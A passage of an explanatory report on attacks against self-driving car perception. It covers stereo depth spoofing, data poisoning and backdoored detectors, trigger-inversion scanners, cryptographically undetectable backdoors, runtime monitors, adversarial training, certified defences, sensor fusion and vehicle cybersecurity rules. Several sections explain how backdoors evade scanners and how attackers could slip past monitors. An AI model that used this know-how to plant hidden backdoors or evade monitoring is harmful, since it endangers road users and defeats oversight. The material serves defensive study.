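A car can also detect an obstacle correctly but misjudge how far away it is. A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the views from two lenses set side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $\delta$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the point is

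$$Z=\frac{fB}{\delta}$$

Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $fB$ is 84, so an obstacle 20 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and gets the shift wrong by two pixels, it will place the obstacle at about 38 metres or about 13.5 metres. The same matching error therefore changes the estimated distance more when it makes the obstacle seem farther away.

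Stereo software can match the wrong pair of points when a scene contains repeated patterns, because several points look alike. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, making an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

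In a test with a real vehicle at a controlled facility, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The car braked because part of a vehicle appeared closer than it really was, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In simulation, the attack could work at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

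Half a second is enough because the brakes have to respond quickly to a sudden obstacle. Making an obstacle seem farther away to cause a collision would probably be harder, because the error would have to last until the car had too little room left to stop, much as a hiding attack has to last throughout the approach to a sign.

Other studies have misled the RealSense, a commercial Intel depth camera that Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a printed patch succeeded in real conditions, but that simply repeating a texture, which had worked in digital images, worked poorly in print. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that simple patterns are enough, but the weakness may depend more on the exact pattern than their abstract suggests.

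*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a stereo camera with a damaged cover over one lens and the other lens left clean. Part of the scene then appeared much closer than it was. Stereo software needs both images to calculate distance, so a second view does not necessarily correct an error in the first.

Developers can buy these cameras as separate components, and a car maker would add its own software and perhaps other sensors. The tests show that finished sensors have the weakness, but not how any particular production car would react.

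### Experiments, vandalism and real attacks

Researchers carried out all the sign and depth attacks described here. In 2020, McAfee called its Tesla experiment "highly academic at this time". Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* quotes the head of McAfee's research team as saying they were not claiming that attackers were likely to drive cars off the road. Those remarks concern one older camera and cannot show whether anyone has tried such an attack since.

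A robotaxi that stops because someone deliberately stands in front of it has correctly detected an obstacle, so this is not an attack on perception. Smashing a sensor is vandalism, and a well-designed car should detect the loss and stop safely.

Vandalism could cause the same errors as a planned attack. Someone who scratches a camera cover out of spite, with no idea how the perception system works, could unknowingly cause it to calculate false distances.

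Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera study, says that depth errors from repeated patterns "can also happen naturally", so a sudden stop beside a fence is not by itself evidence of an attack.

An investigator could test whether a particular object caused a failure by driving the same model of car, with the same software version, past it repeatedly and then repeating the test without the object. If the car still had a sign stored from one run during the next, that could spoil the comparison. Ma and colleagues prevented this by moving the car away from the site after every pass and checking that it had cleared its memory.

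## Can a targeted failure be found by testing or caught while driving?

An investigator who suspects that a roadside object made a car fail can remove the object and drive past again. A fault in the model can't be checked this way, and the first evidence available is usually test results that look normal.

### How an audit can miss an attack

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector normally misses 5% of every group. An attack then raises the miss rate to 40% for a group that makes up 1% of the pedestrians and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

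| | All pedestrians | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected misses before the attack | 500 | 5 |
| Expected misses after the attack | 535 | 40 |
| Miss rate after the attack | 5.35% | 40% |
| Standard error of a 5% miss rate | 0.22 points | 2.2 points |
| Rise in standard errors | 1.6 | 16 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a measured rate. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ people, it is

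$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The overall rate rises by only 0.35 percentage points, to 5.35%, which is 1.6 standard errors. About one unpoisoned detector in 18 would do as badly by chance, so a developer would have little reason to look further. Within the group, the standard error is ten times as large, but the rate rises by 35 percentage points, or 16 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce.

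If a group makes up a share $g$ of the test set, checking it separately is $1/\sqrt{g}$ times as sensitive as checking everyone together. To get a 16-standard-error result from the overall rate, the developer would have to test the detector on a million pedestrians, and even then the result would not show which pedestrians it was missing.

Testers therefore have to know which group to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about a bank that buys a model for approving loans. Random spot checks can confirm that the model is accurate overall but will not reveal wrong answers on rare kinds of application.

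Miss rates already differ between groups, so testers also need to know a group's normal rate. Running the old and new versions of a detector on the same images helps them see which people only the new version misses.

All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. If a dishonest contractor labelled both the training and the test images, and drew no boxes around the group's members in either set, failing to detect them would not count as a miss. A detector that did find them would score worse, because those detections would count as false alarms.

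### Searching for weak groups automatically

A slice is a part of the test data whose members have something in common. Slice discovery is an automatic search for slices on which a model does badly. If the images have labels for traits such as age, clothing and lighting, a program can calculate the miss rate for every combination of traits and list the worst. Without such labels, it can use a neural network to cluster similar images of pedestrians and pick out the clusters with unusually many misses. A person then looks at the images in each of these clusters and tries to work out what they share.

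Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to label. Jagielski and colleagues used it to choose most of their poisoning targets, so a defender with a network similar to theirs might well recover the same groups. The defender might miss those groups if the two networks had different designs, just as the attack weakened when the victim's network had a different design from the attackers'.

A group of 100 people with 40 misses would be near the top of almost any list. Rare combinations of traits are much harder to find. Suppose the attack affects only people with three particular traits, each occurring independently in 10% of pedestrians. Only about 10 of the 10,000 pedestrians have all three, and the attack raises their expected misses from 0.5 to 4.

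Chance alone would produce four or more misses in a group of 10 about one time in 1,000. With labels for 30 traits, there are 4,060 combinations of three. If each combination matched only 10 people, about four unaffected combinations would have at least as many misses as the attacked one. Clustering does no better if it puts the 10 victims in a group with 90 other people. The cluster's expected misses rise from 5 to 8.5, an increase of again only 1.6 standard errors.

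The search can still produce a shortlist of suspicious combinations. The tester could then collect 100 new photographs for each one. The attacked combination would show about 40 misses, while the others would fall back to about 5. This method stops being practical when a fourth trait leaves only one matching person in the test set, because the attacked combination may never reach the shortlist.

Slice discovery searches the tester's data for failures, so it can find ordinary weaknesses, subpopulation attacks and backdoors with natural triggers, but not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that data.

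### How scanners reconstruct a trigger

Backdoor scanners try to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes the usual method, trigger inversion. The scanner takes a few clean images and searches for a single change that makes the model give them all the same wrong label. In a common version, the change is a pattern $p$ that replaces the image wherever a mask $m$ equals 1, and the search tries to make this quantity small:

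$$\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\,t\big)+\sigma\,|m|$$

Here $x_i$ are the clean images, $t$ is the wrong label being tested, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $t$. The last term penalises large patches, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the penalty. A large enough patch will fool almost any model, but if a very small one works on every image, someone may have trained the model to respond to it. The scanner repeats the search for each possible label.

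Object detectors make this search far longer. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ways to turn one class into another, and the detector considers many possible boxes in every image. In TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one round on object detectors, teams had 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners built for image classifiers needed 50 hours on average.

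ODSCAN, a scanner developed by one of the teams, took a few hundred seconds. It first picks the few pairs of classes that seem most likely to be involved in an attack. It then places a trial patch near objects of the victim class and, after a few steps, concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly to the patch. On 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

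Clean detectors can cause false alarms because they also respond to some patches by accident. Reese and colleagues say that such patches can work more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these rates overlap, the scanner also considers how confident the detector becomes in the wrong label.

ODSCAN did much worse on backdoors that another team had planted. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on 216 detectors in which the trigger affects every object in the scene. It classified all of them as clean. ODSCAN looks for one class turning into another, and these backdoors have no such pair of classes. The researchers were promoting a rival scanner, but the mismatch they describe plausibly explains the failure.

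Their own scanner, DistScan, does not look for a trigger. A detector generates many more candidate boxes than it reports. DistScan runs the detector on clean images and calculates each class's share of the candidates, $B$, then compares these shares with the class shares in the training data, $R$:

$$\text{JS}(B,R)=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\log\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\log\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

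The result is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. Planting a backdoor seems to distort the detector's shares even without a trigger, so DistScan flags models with a high result.

DistScan classified 97% of the models correctly and raised almost no false alarms. However, Wang and colleagues set each scanner's threshold to whatever worked best on the models being tested, which a real tester could not do. They also tested the scanners on 360 models with other attacks and detector designs, measuring how often each scanner gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. DistScan did so 87% of the time and ODSCAN 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

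Neither scanner is well suited to detecting an attack on a small natural group. Such an attack has no artificial trigger for ODSCAN to reconstruct, and it hardly changes each class's share of the candidate boxes. If people normally account for 30% of the boxes, and the attack makes the detector lose 35% of the boxes for 1% of people, the share for all people falls only to about 29.9%.

### What TrojAI concluded

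Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the competition rounds. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, is faster but became less reliable on large models.

Both approaches had trouble with unfamiliar backdoors. Trigger inversion assumes the trigger is small and consistent. Many scanners also depended heavily on details of the models used to develop them, such as the learning rate, and the teams spent much of their effort tuning for each round. ODSCAN's poor results outside the competition are consistent with this. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

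The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most of its training photographs of cows include grass. Natural trojans cause false alarms about tampering, but finding them is still useful because an attacker could exploit them.

A reconstructed trigger can also help an investigator work out who was at risk, if people can recognise it. In a competition, 100 people looked at one team's reconstructions of triggers from an image classifier and chose the answer from eight options. For backdoors activated by everyday objects, 88% recognised a sandwich and 85% a fork, but only 3% recognised an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

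An attacker who knows about trigger inversion can design a backdoor to evade it. Researchers in the programme built one that blocks the gradual search most scanners rely on, and report that it remained as effective as before. The programme also found no method that could guarantee complete removal of a backdoor once it was detected. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from.

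### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are beyond any scanner that could finish in a reasonable time, if standard assumptions in cryptography are true. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this using an exact definition of undetectability. Let $f$ be a model from honest training, $f'$ one from the attacker's version of the training, and $T$ any test that answers 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

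$$\big|\Pr[T(f')=1]-\Pr[T(f)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed.

One of their constructions works on any classifier but hides the backdoor only from testers who query the model without looking inside. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. When part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the altered model outputs the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

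Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the model's parameters and its training data. The attacker uses the correct training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. For one type of network, finding the backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on these problems being hard. For another type of network, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

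This stronger result covers only networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the weights of these networks must come from a known random distribution. It also notes that a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. A modern object detector has many layers, and training changes their weights.

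*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Then even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing at whether the network has a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. An attacker might use a similar effect to make a detector overlook a pedestrian, but this backdoor does not do that.

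The proofs also don't cover failures on natural groups. For a backdoor to be undetectable, the inputs that activate it must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If a detector misses 40% of a group that makes up 1% of pedestrians, the failures are too common to meet this condition, and a tester with enough correctly labelled images can find the problem by checking that group.

These backdoors would also be hard to activate from the roadside. A digital signature has to reach the model almost exactly as written, and camera noise or a change of angle would probably corrupt it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the signature less fragile. An attacker whose malware can alter the camera feed would not have this problem.

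An attacker who can only poison training data needs a rule that a model can learn from labelled examples. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can learn the rule in the same way. Suppose the attack fails on 5% of inputs with the trigger and activates on 2% of inputs without it. A defender who repeats the training with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can expect a copy of the rule that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

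This result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and Kaneko's experiments used language models. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used 1,779 examples for the backdoor triggered by an everyday item. A car maker could not wait for that many missed pedestrians, but once a few incidents had revealed the item, the company could search its stored footage for more examples.

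### Checks while the car is driving

A monitor in the car can check for signs of an error without knowing its cause, for example by comparing consecutive camera frames. If a pedestrian vanishes halfway across an empty road, the detector has probably made a mistake. Like tracking, this can catch an attack that starts after the car has detected someone, but not a model that misses the same person in every frame.

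Ordinary detectors also lose people briefly, so the monitor has to tolerate short gaps or it will raise constant false alarms. The malware that Jha and colleagues designed exploited this tolerance with very short attacks.

Sensors can also check each other. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated three distance sensors side by side, all measuring the same object. If the object is straight ahead of sensor 2, and sensor 1 is a distance $a$ to the side and measures $s_1$, then sensor 2 should measure

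$$\hat{s}_2=\sqrt{s_1^2-a^2}$$

With $a$ at 1 metre and $s_1$ at 10.05 metres, the expected reading is 10 metres. The monitor adds up the differences between expected and actual readings and raises an alarm if the total exceeds about 0.27 metres. It also checks whether any reading has changed implausibly fast.

Both checks responded clearly when the researchers changed a sensor's reading to 0.1 metres, as if an obstacle had appeared, or to 100 metres, as if the real one had vanished. But about 5% of normal readings also exceeded the limit. At ten readings a second, that would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring three readings in a row to exceed the limit would reduce this to about one every 13 minutes, if the errors were independent.

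Higgins and colleagues did not test the monitor against an attacker who knew about it. Someone who could slowly shift all three readings together by matching amounts should be able to avoid both checks. The method also can't catch a poisoned camera model, because the distance sensors would be working correctly. To catch that, a monitor would have to compare the camera's list of objects with the LiDAR measurements.

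Anomaly detection compares the car's current data with a model of its normal behaviour. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested it on a small model car while blinding its depth camera with a laser. In one test, the best of seven methods caught all 13,902 attack samples and wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones (4%).

The results over the whole dataset were much weaker. The same method caught 89% of attack samples, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 22% of normal ones. The researchers had trained it on examples of the laser attack, so the experiment does not show that it would recognise unfamiliar attacks, which is supposed to be the main advantage of anomaly detection. They also did not test it against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

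A monitor that watches how the car moves may not detect a targeted miss before the collision. A car that has not detected a pedestrian drives as it would on an empty road, so its speed and steering may look normal.

Tsai and colleagues also tested a check on the software. The car's computer regularly calculates a hash of the files containing the detector's parameters and settings. A hash is a short code derived from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes it. If the hash doesn't match a stored value, the computer switches to a backup detector and restores the original files.

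The check caught every change at all the speeds tested, with one, three or five seconds between checks. In one timed run, it detected the tampering within 0.03 seconds and restored the files 0.002 seconds later. Detection this fast probably depends on when the change happens. With five seconds between checks, a car travelling at 45 mph could cover about 100 metres before the tampering is detected.

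Hash checks should cause few false alarms, because an unchanged file always gives the same hash. A false alarm would most likely come from a legitimate update whose new hash nobody had stored. An informed attacker would have to replace the stored hash or disable the comparison program to defeat the check. The check would also miss malware that alters camera images without changing the files.

The check shows only that the model is the one the developer approved. If someone poisoned it before approval, the hash will match on every drive. A backup detector trained on the same poisoned data would probably miss the same people.

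## How can perception be hardened, and what do the rules require?

Tests and monitors can reveal a targeted failure, but developers would rather build perception systems that resist attacks. Researchers have proposed defences for nearly every stage, from the labelling of training images to the sensors on the finished car. The researchers mostly report average results, which can hide a failure in a small group.

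### Training models on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, a program searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error $L$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

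The limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change the model is trained to withstand. Most of the computing goes into searching for $\delta$. If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

Early results overstated how much adversarial training protects semantic segmentation models. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked existing models with stronger methods and found that adversarial training had given them little or no robustness. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, had to train entirely on adversarial examples to get reasonably robust models, and this made the models less accurate. Croce and colleagues cut training time by up to a factor of six by starting from image classifiers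 that were already robust.

Their models labelled more pixels correctly under attack than any others examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024). But they scored badly on a measure that averages over the classes in each image, which suggests that they protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a street image is 70% road, 29% buildings and 1% pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label the pedestrian as road. The model still labels 99% of the pixels correctly, but the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the three classes, falls from 100% to about 66%. A developer who looked only at the share of correct pixels could conclude that the attack had failed.

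Object detectors pose a further problem because a patch can appear almost anywhere in the image. *IPG* (2025) points out that there are too many placements to compute a new patch at every training step. Developers therefore train on a limited selection of attacks, which may not protect the detector against others.

*AdROD* (2026) tested this with digitally altered images, using a semi-transparent perturbation aimed at stop signs. Two detectors had been trained against solid patches, one on stop signs and the other on people. The one trained on people did noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to both the wrong class and the wrong type of patch, but both detectors had been trained on the wrong type, so the class probably made the difference. If so, hardening a detector for one kind of object may give much less protection for another.

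### When robustness favours some classes

Adversarial training can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found large differences in accuracy between the ten classes of CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, whether or not the images were attacked. Ordinary training did not produce similar differences. They concluded that adversarial training sacrifices performance on the classes that are already difficult.

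A model that gives each input a single score shows how this can happen. Suppose class A's scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and class B's with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. The two classes are equally common, and the model answers "A" above some cut-off and "B" below it. An attacker can push any score 1.5 towards the other class. Ordinary training picks the cut-off with the fewest errors on clean data, while adversarial training picks the one with the fewest errors under attack.

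| Error rate | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training for the worst-off class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no attack | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Class B, no attack | 3.0% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Class A, under attack | 23.4% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| Class B, under attack | 12.8% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Average, under attack | 18.1% | 14.6% | 15.9% |

Ordinary training puts the cut-off close to class A, because B's scores are more spread out. An attack then pushes a large part of class A across it. Adversarial training moves the cut-off away from A, which prevents more errors in A than it adds in B. The average improves, but class B does worse both with and without an attack. The numbers are invented, and real models need not behave this badly.

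Later studies found the same kind of gap. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across datasets, model designs and training schedules, and adversarial training seemed to make them worse. One reason was that some classes share more features with others. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that Benz and colleagues measured accuracy gaps of more than 30 percentage points under attack.

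The last column of the table shows the usual remedy, which is to train for the worst-off class. If $L_g$ is the average error of class $g$ under attack, training looks for the parameters that make the largest of these errors as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, a program gives more weight to the classes that perform worst. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) derives a formula for the best weights. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) instead adjusts the strength of the training attacks for each class, and reports that accuracy for the worst class was 5–10% higher than with other methods. These approaches usually make the average somewhat worse, as in the table. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that changing the class weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

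Even measuring success is hard when a class has few test images. Tiny-ImageNet, a common test set, has only 50 per class, so chance alone typically moves a 50% error rate by about 7 points. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average for the worst tenth of classes, partly for this reason and partly because results for the single worst class were so low.

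These experiments compare classes of everyday photographs, so they don't show whether the same training would narrow the gap between children and adults. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and it relies on correct labels. If someone has poisoned a group's labels, that group will have a high error, and giving it extra weight could make the model learn the false labels more thoroughly.

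### Covering the patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a particular input. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes such a defence against patches that hide objects. It masks a different part of the image in each of several copies, runs an ordinary detector on each copy and combines the results.

If a mask covers everything the attacker changed, the masked image is the same as it would have been without the attack. A tester can therefore use a clean image to check every position where a patch could be. If, for each position, some mask covers the patch and the detector still finds the pedestrian, no patch of that size can hide that pedestrian, whatever its pattern.

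In tests on three datasets, including the driving images of KITTI, this raised the share of objects with a guarantee by about 10 to 40 percentage points over an earlier defence, DetectorGuard. The guarantee holds only for images where the tester knows the right answer, so on the road a developer must rely on new images resembling the tested ones.

Pedestrians who appear small in the image benefit least. One attack that *ObjectSeeker* considers is a square patch covering 1% of the image, or about 72 pixels on each side in an image of 1024 by 512 pixels. A person who appears 70 pixels tall would fit inside that patch, so any mask that removed it could remove the person too. Children would lose the guarantee at a shorter distance than adults because they look smaller. In the *AdROD* tests, the defence was also less effective when the patch overlapped its target, as a patch on someone's clothing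 would.

The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, not those that make false objects appear. It also doesn't cover disturbances spread over the whole image, like the universal perturbation that hid pedestrians from a segmentation network. Masking also cannot repair a poisoned detector, because a model that misses someone in the original image will probably miss them in the masked copies.

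The other drawback is the amount of computing required. With 30 masked copies of each frame and 30 frames a second, the car would have to run its detector 900 times a second for each camera. Researchers are still developing certified masking, as in *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026).

### Outvoting poisoned data

Having many models vote is the most popular way to get a mathematically proven defence against poisoning, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). Levine and Feizi described the basic version in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many separate shares, and the developer trains one model on each share. The system then uses the answer that gets the most votes. Each poisoned example is in only one share, so it can corrupt only one model.

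Suppose an attacker adds $r$ poisoned examples. At worst, they corrupt $r$ models, all of which switch from the right answer to the runner-up. Every switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by two. The right answer is certain to win if

$$\text{lead} > 2r$$

Suppose 640 of 1,000 models detect a pedestrian and 360 do not, a lead of 280 votes. With 139 poisoned examples, the right answer still wins by at least 501 to 499, but 140 could produce a tie. Changing an existing example's label can count as two poisoned examples, because it removes one example and adds another that may belong to a different share.

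On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* guaranteed the right answer for at least half of the test images even if an attacker had added or removed more than 500 training images. Digits are easy to learn from small shares of the data, but pedestrians are much harder, and rare kinds of pedestrian are harder still.

Suppose a training set contains $M$ examples of a group, and a model needs $c$ of them to recognise the group reliably. The developer can then make at most $M/c$ shares. Even if every model votes correctly, the guarantee covers only

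$$r < \frac{M}{2c}$$

The dataset from the discussion of poisoning has 200,000 pedestrians, 6,000 of them in the target group. If $c$ is 100, the developer could make 2,000 shares for pedestrians in general and withstand almost 1,000 poisoned examples. But each model would then learn from only three members of the group. To give each model 100 of them, the developer could make only 60 shares, which would withstand at most 29 poisoned examples, far fewer than the 300 or so that the dishonest annotator in that discussion could mislabel.

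A more sophisticated defence than voting may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

Scarce labels also limit voting defenses on networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), a simple vote became less accurate as the number of shares grew. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the researchers could typically use only about ten shares, which left almost no guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

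*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer models by calculating how each one responds to changed labels, instead of assuming that a single false label can always flip a model's vote. Using fewer models could help small groups, since each model would train on more examples of them. So far, the calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks and covers only changed labels.

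In the methods described here, the models vote on a single answer for each input. To use these methods on a detector, a developer would also have to decide which boxes from different models refer to the same person. The car would have to run every model on every frame, or 1,800 runs a second for 60 models at 30 frames a second.

### Does a second sensor help?

Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, usually cameras with LiDAR or radar. It can protect against an attack that fools only one sensor, but how well depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors.

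Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently of each other. A car that reacts when either one detects a pedestrian misses only 0.25%, but an attacker can make it brake for a pedestrian who isn't there by fooling a single sensor. If the car requires both sensors to agree, it misses 9.75%, and an attacker can hide someone by fooling a single sensor. With a third sensor of the same quality and a majority vote, the car misses about 0.7%, and either kind of attack has to fool two sensors.

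An attacker can try to fool all of a car's sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), researchers designed a physical object that neither sensor's detector would recognise, so that a car would drive into it. They report a success rate of over 90% across several types of object and fusion methods, and they made a physical version and recorded it with real sensors. The object endangers the people in the car, but it would hide only itself, not a pedestrian beside it.

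*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) replied that an attacker may not need to fool both sensors. Many fusion models combine camera and LiDAR data inside one network, so false camera data can affect the output even when the LiDAR data are correct. The researchers attacked such models through the camera alone, although it normally contributes less than the LiDAR to detecting objects in three dimensions. Different models had different weaknesses, so the attack had to vary with the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the same problem for cars that combine cameras with radar.

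Fusion still makes some attacks harder. In the backdoor experiments by Chaturvedi and colleagues, the attack hid vehicles less reliably from a detector that combined LiDAR with a camera.

For a small group, the benefit of a second sensor depends on whether both sensors miss the same people. If each sensor misses a quarter of children and their errors are independent, both miss only about 6% of children. If they miss the same children, perhaps because those children are small and far away, the figure stays at 25%. Poisoned labels could also cause shared misses, because developers may train the camera and LiDAR models on the same set of labelled boxes. A person missing from those labels would be unlabelled in both models' training data.

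### Checking data before training and models before delivery

Certified voting limits the damage from bad data, but a developer can also try to keep bad data out. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this when collecting, labelling and selecting images, and later when maintaining the dataset. Under their framework, developers work out what could go wrong with a dataset and use that to set requirements for it.

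Even a small check on labelling can expose a targeted attack if the developer sorts the results by group. Suppose a dishonest annotator labels 10,000 pedestrians but leaves all 300 members of the target group without a box, and a second annotator relabels a random 1% of the pedestrians. The chance that the sample includes none of the 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

On average, the sample contains three members of the group and 97 other people. If honest annotators overlook 2% of pedestrians, the check finds about five missing boxes, three from the group and two from ordinary mistakes. About one honest annotator in 20 would miss at least five, so the total is only slightly suspicious. But all three members of the group are missing, which would happen by chance about once in 125,000 samples at the ordinary error rate. A developer who checked many groups would have to allow for the extra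 coincidences this produces, then relabel more images from the suspicious group.

This check relies on the second annotator being honest and independent of the first. It does not protect against a backdoor already in a pretrained model, and the developer would have to control that risk through the choice of supplier. The US connected-vehicle rule restricts suppliers by country of ownership.

Once a model has passed its tests, the developer can sign the file digitally, and the car can refuse any model without a valid signature. This stops someone from swapping the model on its way to the car, but like a hash check, it cannot detect poisoning that happened before the developer signed the file.

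### What the cybersecurity rules cover

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle standards. The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the car security company VicOne.

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, which the authorities reassess at least every three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers, and show that it has dealt with them. An approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the promised measures. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks on cars already on the road, report at least once a year, and make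 sure investigators can analyse an attack afterwards.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several match attacks described earlier, such as malware, staff who abuse their access, parts designed to enable an attack, and tampering with sensor data. Against such tampering, the annex suggests comparing different sources of information, which is the idea behind sensor fusion.

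The annex also lists the threat that someone corrupts software before an update, even though the update process works properly. A poisoned detector could fit this description, but the listed remedy, a secure update procedure, would still deliver it to every car.

Regulation 155 does not mention training data, labels or adversarial examples. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and an altered road sign does not change any of the car's components. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could still ask about such attacks, but the regulation does not require a test for them. It also does not require manufacturers to assess whether an attack affects some road users more than others.

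VicOne describes ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, as widely used to meet Regulation 155. Following the standard can help a manufacturer organise the work, but it does not measure the perception system's miss rate.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act addresses these attacks more directly, but its Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the Act. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model err. For the exempt vehicles, the Commission only has to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under type-approval law.

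### What the safety rules cover

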